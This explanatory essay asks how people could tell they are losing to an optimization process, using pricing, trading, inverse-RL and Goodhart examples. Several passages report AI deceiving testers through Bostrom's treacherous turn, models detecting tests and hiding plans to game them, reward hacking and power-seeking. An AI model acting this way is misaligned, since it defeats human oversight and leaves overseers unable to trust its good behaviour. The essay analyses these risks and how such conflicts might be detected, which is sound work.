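# Could humans detect that they are on the losing side of an optimization process?

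## What would it mean to be losing without being attacked?

An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards some outcomes over others, whether or not it has intentions. Examples include profit-seeking firms, markets, natural selection and AI systems working through tasks. People live among many such processes and gain from most of them. But a process can also leave people steadily worse off without any hostile act they could point to, and some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI to do this on a very large scale. Whether people could detect the harm depends on what they could observe, how early they could observe it, and how far they could trust that evidence.

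The German petrol market is a small, well-measured example. From about 2017, stations could buy software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices and then resets the station's price, usually with no human involved. Drivers at these stations saw nothing odd, since the price was posted, nobody forced them to buy, and nearby stations charged much the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs) at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without them. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

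Two of the four economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), had already summarized the work under the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They reported that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted the software, compared with those where none did. Once all the stations in an area had the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. A station has little reason to undercut its rivals if doing so won't win customers. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anti-competitive conduct by any petrol brand or software firm, and they noted that adopting such software independently would be legal in most countries. Higher margins alone could have other causes, such as better targeting of prices, but the difference between stations with and without competitors points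 to weaker competition.

A station using the software is an optimizer, meaning an optimization process that is a single agent, such as a firm, a person or an AI system. The local market is an optimization process with nobody in charge. Drivers are the weaker party because they can predict and steer prices less well than the process they face. They are also on the losing side, because the more the process raises margins, the worse off they are. A weaker party is not always on the losing side. A patient under anaesthetic is much weaker than the surgeon but benefits when the surgeon succeeds.

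In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences and finding what fraction are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the optimization. A weaker party often cannot use this measure because it does not know the optimizer's preferences. Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* does not require that knowledge. He defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. For example, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house at night, the builders put up another in the morning. The system does not need a mind, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, but balls bouncing around a billiard table do not, because nudging one of them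 changes where they come to rest.

### Four separate questions

Someone who suspects that they are on the losing side might be asking any of these:

1. Is my position getting worse?
2. Is something steering it?
3. Does whatever is steering it have aims that conflict with mine?
4. Can I still reverse the loss?

The "aims" of a process without intentions are just the outcomes it pushes towards. Evidence can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

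A driver who keeps receipts can learn that fuel is taking more of her wages. But more expensive crude oil, a new tax and pricing software would all produce the same receipts, so she does not know whether anything is steering her costs. Large investors can have the opposite problem. They know that high-speed traders are trying to beat them to a price, but they may have no idea how much they lose. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied the races in which fast firms try to trade on a price that is a fraction of a second out of date. Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so they show the winning trade but not that other firms were competing for it. The economists used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, from 43 days. A summary by the US National Bureau of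 Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), reports that they found about 71,000 races a day in the shares of the FTSE 350 index, worth on average about two pounds each. The economists estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Steering can be obvious even when its purpose is unclear. Suppose a neighbour moves the timber on Flint's building site every night and finds it back in place every morning. She can be confident that somebody wants a house there, but she still doesn't know whether it will block her light.

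People can also know about a conflict of aims without knowing whether they are losing by it. The American broker Robinhood charged no commission on trades and earned most from trading firms, which paid it for sending them its customers' orders. A customer who knew this could see that Robinhood had a reason to care about those payments as well as her price. She could not have told whether she was losing, because the saved commission might have outweighed a worse price. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, worked it out by comparing Robinhood with other brokers. It put the customers' combined loss at $34.1 million after allowing for the saved commissions (SEC, 2020). Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

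Whether a loss can be reversed is also a separate question. A tenant on a monthly lease knows that she can leave, whether or not her rent is fair. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat reversibility as the decisive test of whether a society has been permanently disempowered. They argue that handing decisions to machines does not amount to permanent disempowerment so long as people keep realistic means of taking the decisions back, such as the option to replace a system or institutions that can revise the arrangement. They also hold that people could lose those means while surviving and even prospering. Comfort is therefore poor evidence that people can still take the decisions back. The point of no return is the time after which the weaker party can no longer reverse its losses, and detecting them later than that is of little use.

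### Two ways of losing to AI

Writers on AI risk describe two situations in which people might lose without noticing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls them "active" and "passive" loss of control, terms it takes from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competition pushes them to or because they trust the results.

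The classic account of the active kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines decades in which smarter machines cause fewer accidents. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better and better, and they release it. Once it is strong enough, it begins to pursue its own aims without regard to the researchers' aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. An AI could make this turn without having planned it from the start. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it might at first have no better method than being helpful. It would then be sincerely useful, and the sponsor would gain from it for years despite their conflicting aims, until the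 AI became able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

An AI could behave like this without hating anybody. Bales (2024) sets out the usual reasoning in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so a system that picks actions to promote a goal will plausibly try to acquire them. Bales is sceptical of parts of this argument and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Some of what the scenario requires already exists, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence that models can learn to hide their plans for gaming a test, but it judges the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how such behaviour would scale up to a loss of control.

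In the passive kind of losing, no system has to intend harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions have needed people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

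Their example is coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy thanks to farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest. The system serves coffee drinkers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody will pay for their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere, and suppliers eventually shift their effort away from serving these people.

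States also depend on people. Even a dictator needs workers to tax, soldiers who obey and a population that mostly complies, and these needs have pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live off oil or other outside income, to show what happens when a state needs its people less. Rulers there can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they answer less to everyone else. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits could be in the same position. This comparison is the best-supported part of the argument because it rests on real countries, but it is imperfect, since an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries and a highly automated state might not. Culture has depended on people too, which has limited the harm it can do. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with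 them, and that limit would weaken if AI systems could keep the belief going.

All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision falls behind one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked. People also can't simply use one institution to repair another. If the state supports citizens out of AI revenue, it replaces their lost income but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

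Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or become richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but people live on investments or public payments. Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, though votes decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural exchange may be livelier than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, or they live under laws they cannot understand and a state that treats human involvement as a security risk.

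Bales distinguishes incapacitation, the loss of people's power to build good lives for themselves, from disenfranchisement, the loss of humanity's influence over where civilization goes. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, which is hard to detect because most of the figures people use to judge how they are doing would improve. Researchers have proposed several measures of influence that might show the decline, but people disagree about whether losing influence is a loss when life is comfortable.

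The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would go so smoothly. He criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh (2024), whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes smaller AI harms accumulating until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they assume that societies do not reflect on their condition, whereas real societies interpret new technology, organize against it and fight over it. This slightly overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to be insufficient. History supports his prediction that societies will resist. But people can only organize against a decline that they believe is happening, so the objection depends on their noticing it in time.

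### What an observer needs

To notice that you are losing, you need something to compare your records with. A null model describes what those records would look like if nothing were working against you. In the petrol study, the comparison was with areas where no station had adopted the software, and in the Robinhood case it was with prices at other brokers. No one could have detected the loss from a single receipt in either case. An observer with a null model can look for signs, meaning observations that are more likely if there is a conflict of aims than if there is none.

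Signs of conflict can produce false alarms, when there is no conflict, and misses, when a real conflict goes undetected. Reducing one usually means accepting more of the other. Assad and colleagues faced this trade-off at an earlier step of their petrol study, when they had to identify which stations had adopted pricing software. Stations do not announce this, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. Because any one habit might change for an unrelated reason, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met that test. Accepting a single change would have produced more false alarms, and requiring all four would have missed more real adopters.

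How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among similar cases. If real conflicts are rare, most alarms from even a careful test will be false, because there are so many more innocent cases to misjudge. False alarms can also do damage. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

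Both AI situations are harder than the petrol market in these respects. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external reference point. Countries that automate at different speeds might provide a partial one, but competition pushes them all in the same direction, and there is no second world without AI to serve as the null model. Bostrom's AI does have a simple null model, which is that a system whose aims do not conflict with ours behaves well. But a system waiting to turn against us also behaves well, and if it conceals its aims perfectly, its conduct gives no sign of them until it turns. Nobody knows the base rate either, because there is no past population of such systems in which to count the treacherous ones.

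## Can a weaker party infer a stronger one's aims by watching it?

Few stronger parties conceal their aims perfectly, so their behaviour should reveal something about what they want. If a man walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, his colleagues assume he prefers the third. Computer scientists study a formal version of this inference. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible, and a reward function specifies how much each situation is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. The same behaviour fits many different goals, which is the main theoretical difficulty for this method and also the difficulty facing a weaker party.

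### Many goals fit one pattern of behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. They considered an easy case, in which the observer knows the environment and the agent never makes a mistake. A reward function R then fits the policy π if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables giving the chance of moving from each situation to each other one, under the agent's policy and under action a. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the future reward the agent can expect from each situation. R fits if the agent could never have done better by choosing a different action.

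Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to change what it is doing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the ambiguity is harmless, since an agent behaves the same whether it counts its reward in dollars or cents. They also use a small maze to illustrate a kind that matters. An agent always takes a shortest route to square x and stops there. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both goals produce the same steps in this maze, so watching for longer doesn't help.

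Moving the walls does help. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, it goes to y rather than x. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rebuild the environment at will could recover the agent's goal as precisely as she liked, with surprisingly few experiments. She would first offer the agent choices between pairs of situations to find which it ranks best and worst. Then, for each remaining situation, she would offer a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best or the worst, and adjust the odds to find where the agent switched.

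Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add and remove walls on a 10-by-10 grid. The most valuable square was worth 10, and the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 somewhere on the grid. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about agents that act somewhat randomly, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. An observer can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching it act with two different degrees of patience or in sufficiently different environments.

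These results are encouraging, but they require the agent to pursue its real goal in every test, as a mouse in a maze will. A party that knows someone is testing it may not do so. Weaker parties also seldom get to rebuild a stronger party's environment to run such tests.

### Goals and mistakes

The problem gets worse if the agent can make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

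A financial adviser who always recommends the fund with the highest fees may want high fees and be good at getting them. She may instead want her clients to pay as little as possible, but mistake the most expensive fund for the cheapest every time. Or she may have no aim and be reading from a list out of habit. All three explanations predict the same recommendations, so another hundred recommendations would not help her clients choose between them.

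A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, which most people would reject as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. By that measure, the absurd explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the goal and the planner, which adds about two minus signs to the program. The explanation from pure habit is also among the simplest available.

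A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify all her biases, including how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the part about reversed goals is hard to avoid, and it matters most here because it concerns the difference between a friend and an enemy.

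People nevertheless read each other's aims fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A regulator watching the adviser, for example, assumes that advisers want money and don't consistently act against their own aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that try to learn what humans want. Their basic theorem applies equally to humans watching a machine, though the humans have one practical advantage. A highly capable system makes few blunders in its own field, so "it wants to help us but keeps failing" becomes harder to believe as its other results improve. But people's assumptions about likely goals come from living among other people, and nobody knows how well those assumptions fit an AI.

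### Similar first steps, predictable endings

Even an agent that makes no mistakes may take a long time to reveal its goal. A woman who wants to found a hospital and a woman who wants a yacht both begin by earning money, and their bank statements may look alike for twenty years. The same intermediate steps tend to serve different final goals, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Bales sets out the argument, based on this tendency, that AI systems would seek money, technology and influence. Someone who watches a system acquire these things learns that it probably has some goal they would serve, which rules out very few goals. Good behaviour can also be an intermediate step, as it is for an AI preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn.

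Convergence does make it easier to see that something is being steered. In an example from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explorers find efficient pipes and superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine. They could conclude that a capable designer built it to move energy around, even if they didn't know what the energy was for.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which is mostly about a different puzzle, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because anyone who could do that could play equally well by making the predicted moves. Yet they could predict with some confidence that it would win. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this Vingean uncertainty after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. An observer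 in this state is more sure of how things will end than of what the stronger party will do next.

Suppose you write down the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You expect the same moves from both programs on any given turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it's probably a blunder, whereas an unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you thought.

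This reasoning works because everybody knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. A patient whose surgeon does something unexpected should usually assume that the surgeon knows better, and feel reassured. Whether a more capable party's surprising move is good or bad news for you depends on whether its aims agree with yours, so you cannot infer its aims from the surprise alone.

A stronger party's results reveal more about its aims than its individual moves do. Arbital suggests that if one short description fits the consequences of many past actions, an observer may guess that those consequences are the goal. Drivers could learn this way that pricing software raises margins, even without understanding how it sets any particular price. But the method can work too late to help, because early results tend to be ones that many goals share, and the most informative result may come only at the end,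 as checkmate does in chess.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system's aims conflict with hers. She watches it work, and it behaves well every time. How much should this reassure her?

If a system with conflicting aims would also behave well every time, its good behavior should not reassure an observer at all. Each good observation is equally likely whether or not the system's aims conflict with the observer's, so an observer who starts with a 10% probability of conflict should still put it at 10% after a million of them.

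Now suppose that a conflicting system slips on 1% of occasions, each independent of the others, and that a harmless one never slips. A conflicting system would get through 100 occasions without a slip with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives a probability of conflict of

(0.1 × 0.366) / (0.1 × 0.366 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.039.

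So 100 clean observations lower her estimate from 10% to about 3.9%, and 239 lower it to below 1%. If the conflicting system slips only once in a thousand occasions, 100 clean observations lower the estimate only to 9.1%, and getting it below 1% takes about 2,400.

The value of a clean record therefore depends on the slip rate, which the observer usually doesn't know. If she thinks half of all conflicting systems never slip, her estimate of the chance of conflict can't fall below about 5.3% however long she watches, because those systems would pass every time.

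Harmless systems also make mistakes. If they slip on 0.5% of occasions, half as often as conflicting ones, then 100 clean observations lower the estimated probability of conflict from 10% to only 6.3%. Seeing a slip raises it from 10% to just 18%, because the slip may well have been an honest error, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

The assumption that occasions are independent is the least realistic part of the calculation. A dishonest cashier may handle thousands of small payments correctly and steal only when there is a large sum in the till and nobody nearby. Her employer learns little about whether she would steal then from watching her handle small payments. Observations are most useful when a party with conflicting aims would gain a lot by misbehaving and believes it is unobserved, but these conditions are hard to arrange. With an AI system, researchers can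 also look for signs of its aims in its internal workings, though this is also difficult.

### Pushing instead of watching

The maze experiments suggest that an observer could also change something and see how the stronger party responds. William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour as a form of control, devised a procedure for this called the test for the controlled variable. It is the main example of a disturbance test, in which the observer pushes a quantity away from its value to see whether something pushes it back. She guesses which quantity someone might be controlling, predicts how far a given push would move it if nobody were, and then applies the push. If the quantity moves as far as she predicted, her guess was wrong. If it barely moves, something is probably holding it in place, and she can look for whatever is counteracting her push.

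An online demonstration, *Detection of Intention*, shows why the push is necessary. Three cars drive behind a red one, but only one is following it on purpose. While the red car keeps to its course, nobody can tell which. When the user steers the red car off that course, the follower turns too. In a companion demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the user moves one of three characters around a screen, and the computer identifies which one by comparing each character's movements with the disturbances applied to it.

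Pushing matters most when the stronger party is good at control, because ordinary statistics can then be badly misleading. For example, suppose a house has a thermostat set to 20°C and, for simplicity, the temperature inside equals the temperature outside plus the degrees the furnace adds.

| Night | Outside (°C) | Furnace adds (°C) | Inside (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 15 | 20 |
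| Wednesday | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Thursday | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A visitor who has never seen a furnace studies these records. The furnace worked four times as hard on Monday as on Thursday, yet the house was no warmer, so he concludes that furnaces don't heat houses. The weather also seems to have no effect on the indoor temperature. The only strong relationship in the table is between the furnace and the weather, so he might even decide that burning fuel makes it colder outside. If he switched off the furnace to save money, he would discover his mistake.

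Now suppose he opens a window on Wednesday, which would normally cool the house by 5°C. The temperature stays at 20°C, and the furnace adds 15 degrees instead of 10. From this one change, he learns that something is using the furnace to hold the temperature steady.

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) reports the same pattern in simulations of a simple controller. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, the correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, although one directly caused the other. The correlation between its output and the outside disturbance was −0.999, although the controller could not sense the disturbance and responded only to its effects. Collecting more data would not have helped, because the controller was removing the correlations that an observer would look for.

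Economists know this trap as "Milton Friedman's thermostat". *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), a newspaper article, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a fairly good one. The speed at which money changed hands rose until 1997 and then fell. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, offset this by letting the money supply grow by 3.2% a year during the rise and 7.5% a year during the fall, and inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman was praising the central bank's skill, but someone who compared only money growth and inflation in those years could have concluded that money has no effect on prices.

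A careful observer can sometimes avoid the trap without intervening. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through the algebra for a householder who sets his heating, slightly imprecisely, by the temperature outside. His small errors break the perfect link between weather and heating, so a statistician who takes both into account can recover the true effect of each. But she must have measured whatever the controller responds to. When Kennaway added an unmeasured disturbance that made up a tenth of the total variation, the output and the measured disturbance together had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity, compared with 1 if everything had been measured.

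The same thing could happen to people watching a powerful firm. Suppose the firm makes just enough concessions to keep public anger below the point where politicians would act. Anger stays steady while the concessions rise and fall, so a researcher finds no relationship between them and reports that the firm has little influence over public opinion. The evidence of the firm's influence gets weaker as the firm gets better at keeping anger steady.

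### What a disturbance test leaves open

A push that meets resistance shows that something is being held steady, but the observer may be wrong about what it is. Suppose someone is keeping a square with sides of 4 cm "the same size" while you stretch it. She could be preserving its area or its perimeter. If you stretch one side to 5 cm, she will make the other 3.2 cm in the first case and 3 cm in the second, and a rough measurement could miss the difference. Similarly, an AI system that keeps customers' ratings high might be maintaining their satisfaction or only the ratings. To find out which, the observer needs a push that affects one without the other. Other pushes can produce confusing results. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat senses the candle's heat and turns the furnace down.

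The push must also be the right size and speed. Kennaway notes that a controller can be detected only when it can cope with the disturbance. A very sudden or violent push overwhelms it, and the quantity moves as if nothing were controlling it. A weaker party's push is more often too small. One customer who changes her spending does not disturb a national market enough for anyone to measure the response.

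Resistance can also come from a process that nobody directs. If the council in a city with scarce housing gives every tenant £50 a month towards the rent, tenants can use the money to bid against one another, so that rents rise and most tenants end up roughly where they started. No landlord needs to have planned this, because each can accept the best offer. Kennaway separates active control from passive equilibrium, such as a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl. A steady push moves the ball a little way up the side, and a harder push moves it further, whereas a good thermostat brings the temperature all the way back. A complete recovery is thus better evidence of active control than a partial one, but some controllers also leave a small error, so the difference is only a rough guide. The distinction between active and passive resistance matters a great deal when tenants decide what to do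 about their rents, but less when they ask whether they are losing, since the money has gone either way.

Finally, a system can control a quantity without working against the people it affects. A thermostat counteracts cooling in a house, and the people who live there want it to. A disturbance test can show the level at which a system holds a quantity, but people have to judge for themselves whether they want it held there.

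Conflict can also exist without any control for the test to detect. A timber company that cuts down an old forest has no interest in keeping the land bare. If the villagers nearby replant it, the company won't stop them, so a disturbance test on the number of trees will show no resistance, even though the villagers have already lost the old forest to the company.

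## What observable signs would a conflict of aims leave?

The villagers can see that their forest has gone, but most losses are harder to spot. People who face a process that doesn't push back, or who can't push hard enough to test it, have to judge by how things turn out. Five patterns are more likely if aims conflict:

1. A proxy improves while the thing it stands for does not.
2. Outcomes respond less to what the weaker party does or wants.
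3. The weaker party can reach fewer outcomes.
4. The other side predicts the weaker party better than the weaker party predicts it.
5. Resources gather beyond what a declared purpose needs.

An innocent process can produce any of them, so each is only as useful as the observer's ability to rule the innocent process out.

### A proxy improves but the goal does not

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose a phone company wants to solve its customers' problems and pays its complaints department for every complaint it closes. Within a year, the department is closing a third more complaints. Customers may be getting more help, or the department may have learned to close complaints without solving the problems behind them.

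The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team whose height is more exceptional than its play. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus a random error. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score 10 points above the mean on the proxy will average 5 points above the mean on the goal.

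In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization leads outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, needed leg braces to walk. The simple model can also fail at the extremes if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors, and among those scores, a higher one tends to mean a worse result. Tests on ordinary cases can miss this.

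Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI model trained with rewards from an automatic scoring system. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring system may learn to favour length, and the AI model then writes longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) described its models as too weak to do this, but said that later ones might be able to. Newer evidence of models hiding their plans to game a test suggests that some now can.

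Only the adversarial form requires someone to work against the people who chose the proxy. People can still be on the losing side in the extremal form, because pushing the proxy further makes them worse off even if nobody intends it.

To tell these explanations apart, the phone company needs a second measure of its goal, one that nobody is paid to improve. It could ring a random sample of customers a month after closing their complaints and ask whether the problem was solved. If the number of solved problems has risen, but by less than closures, regressional Goodhart is enough to explain the gap. If the number has stayed flat or fallen, the company could announce that it will check billing complaints and secretly check the rest too. Staff who misunderstand their target should do about equally badly on both groups of complaints, while staff who are gaming it should do much better on billing.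 The comparison isn't conclusive, because honest people also take more care when they expect a check.

Bad luck can produce the same reading. If a faulty software update brings in thousands of hard-to-resolve complaints, closures may rise while more customers go unhelped.

### Outcomes respond less to what people want

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to respond less to people once they no longer need people's work or cooperation. An observer could check for this by measuring how much more likely an outcome becomes as more people want it. Political scientists have tried to do so for US policy, but have had difficulty interpreting the results even with good records.

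Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They took people at the middle of the income distribution to represent average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile to represent economic elites. They estimated how strongly each group's support predicted adoption, first considering each group alone and then all of them together. Bashir (2015) reprints the results:

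| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to tell from outcomes which group has more influence. Across the policies, their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. When Bashir swapped the coefficients for the middle (0.03) and the affluent (0.76), the model still predicted almost as many of the policy changes. Even with interest groups included as well, the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

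An obvious remedy is to look at the policies on which the two groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that majorities of the affluent and the middle agreed on 89.6% of the policies and disagreed on 185. The affluent got their way on 98 of these and the middle on 87, a difference that chance could easily produce. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. When only they wanted a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle wanted it.

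These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the affluent nearly always win, but they do not show that the middle has influence. If legislators decided the 185 disputes by tossing a coin, each group would win about half of them without influencing any. Gilens draws this distinction between influencing policy and getting the policy one wants in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*.

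Gilens's earlier remedy was to keep only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 10th and 90th income percentiles, this left 723 policies, and the estimated relationship between support and adoption was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. But Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that this selection distorts the estimates. Policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, for whatever reason, and they tended to have low support among the poor. More support from the poor went with a higher chance of adoption both among these policies and among those the poor liked more. Combining the two sets hid that relationship, because policies with low support from the poor often passed. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. When Enns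 accounted for which group liked a policy more, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

Enns also simulated a country in which both groups had equal influence. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. When Enns simulated a country in which the poor had no influence, a corrected method still gave them 0.31, because their wishes resembled those of the people with influence. He concludes that we cannot tell from the data whose preferences policy follows. The 2014 study used a different method, but Enns found that its result depends heavily on an estimate of survey error that he considers too high.

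In 2016, Gilens and Page wrote in a passage carried by Election Law Blog that none of their earlier critics' objections, alone or combined, undermined their central claims. Enns's work on Simpson's paradox, which came a decade later, is a more serious challenge. When he treated the public as a single group, its support predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. This weakens the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it does not show that they have an equal share.

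In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the work with Enns and asked whether the political conclusion changes much, since the very rich presumably still have far more influence than anyone else. Enns agreed that they probably do, but the surveys contain almost nothing about them. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The study had no measure of what billionaires wanted, so it could not test whether they were steering policy. It also covered only proposals that pollsters had asked about, so it could miss influence over which proposals got that far.

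Even a real fall in responsiveness may have a cause other than a conflict of aims. A council that has run out of money, for example, stops responding to residents even if its members want to help them.

Where people formally approve an AI system's decisions, their control can be tested more directly. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending the human overseer some decisions that she ought to reject. If she approves them anyway, her approval gives her little control over what the system does. A reply points out that this test could miss other failures, such as an overseer who notices a problem but keeps quiet because she fears liability, or an institution that is slow to act on her warning.

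### Fewer outcomes are within reach

A woman whose town has lost its railway line and two of its three employers may live much as she did before, but there are fewer different futures that she could bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment. In the notation of *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), somewhat simplified, it is

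𝔈 = max over p(A) of I(A; S′).

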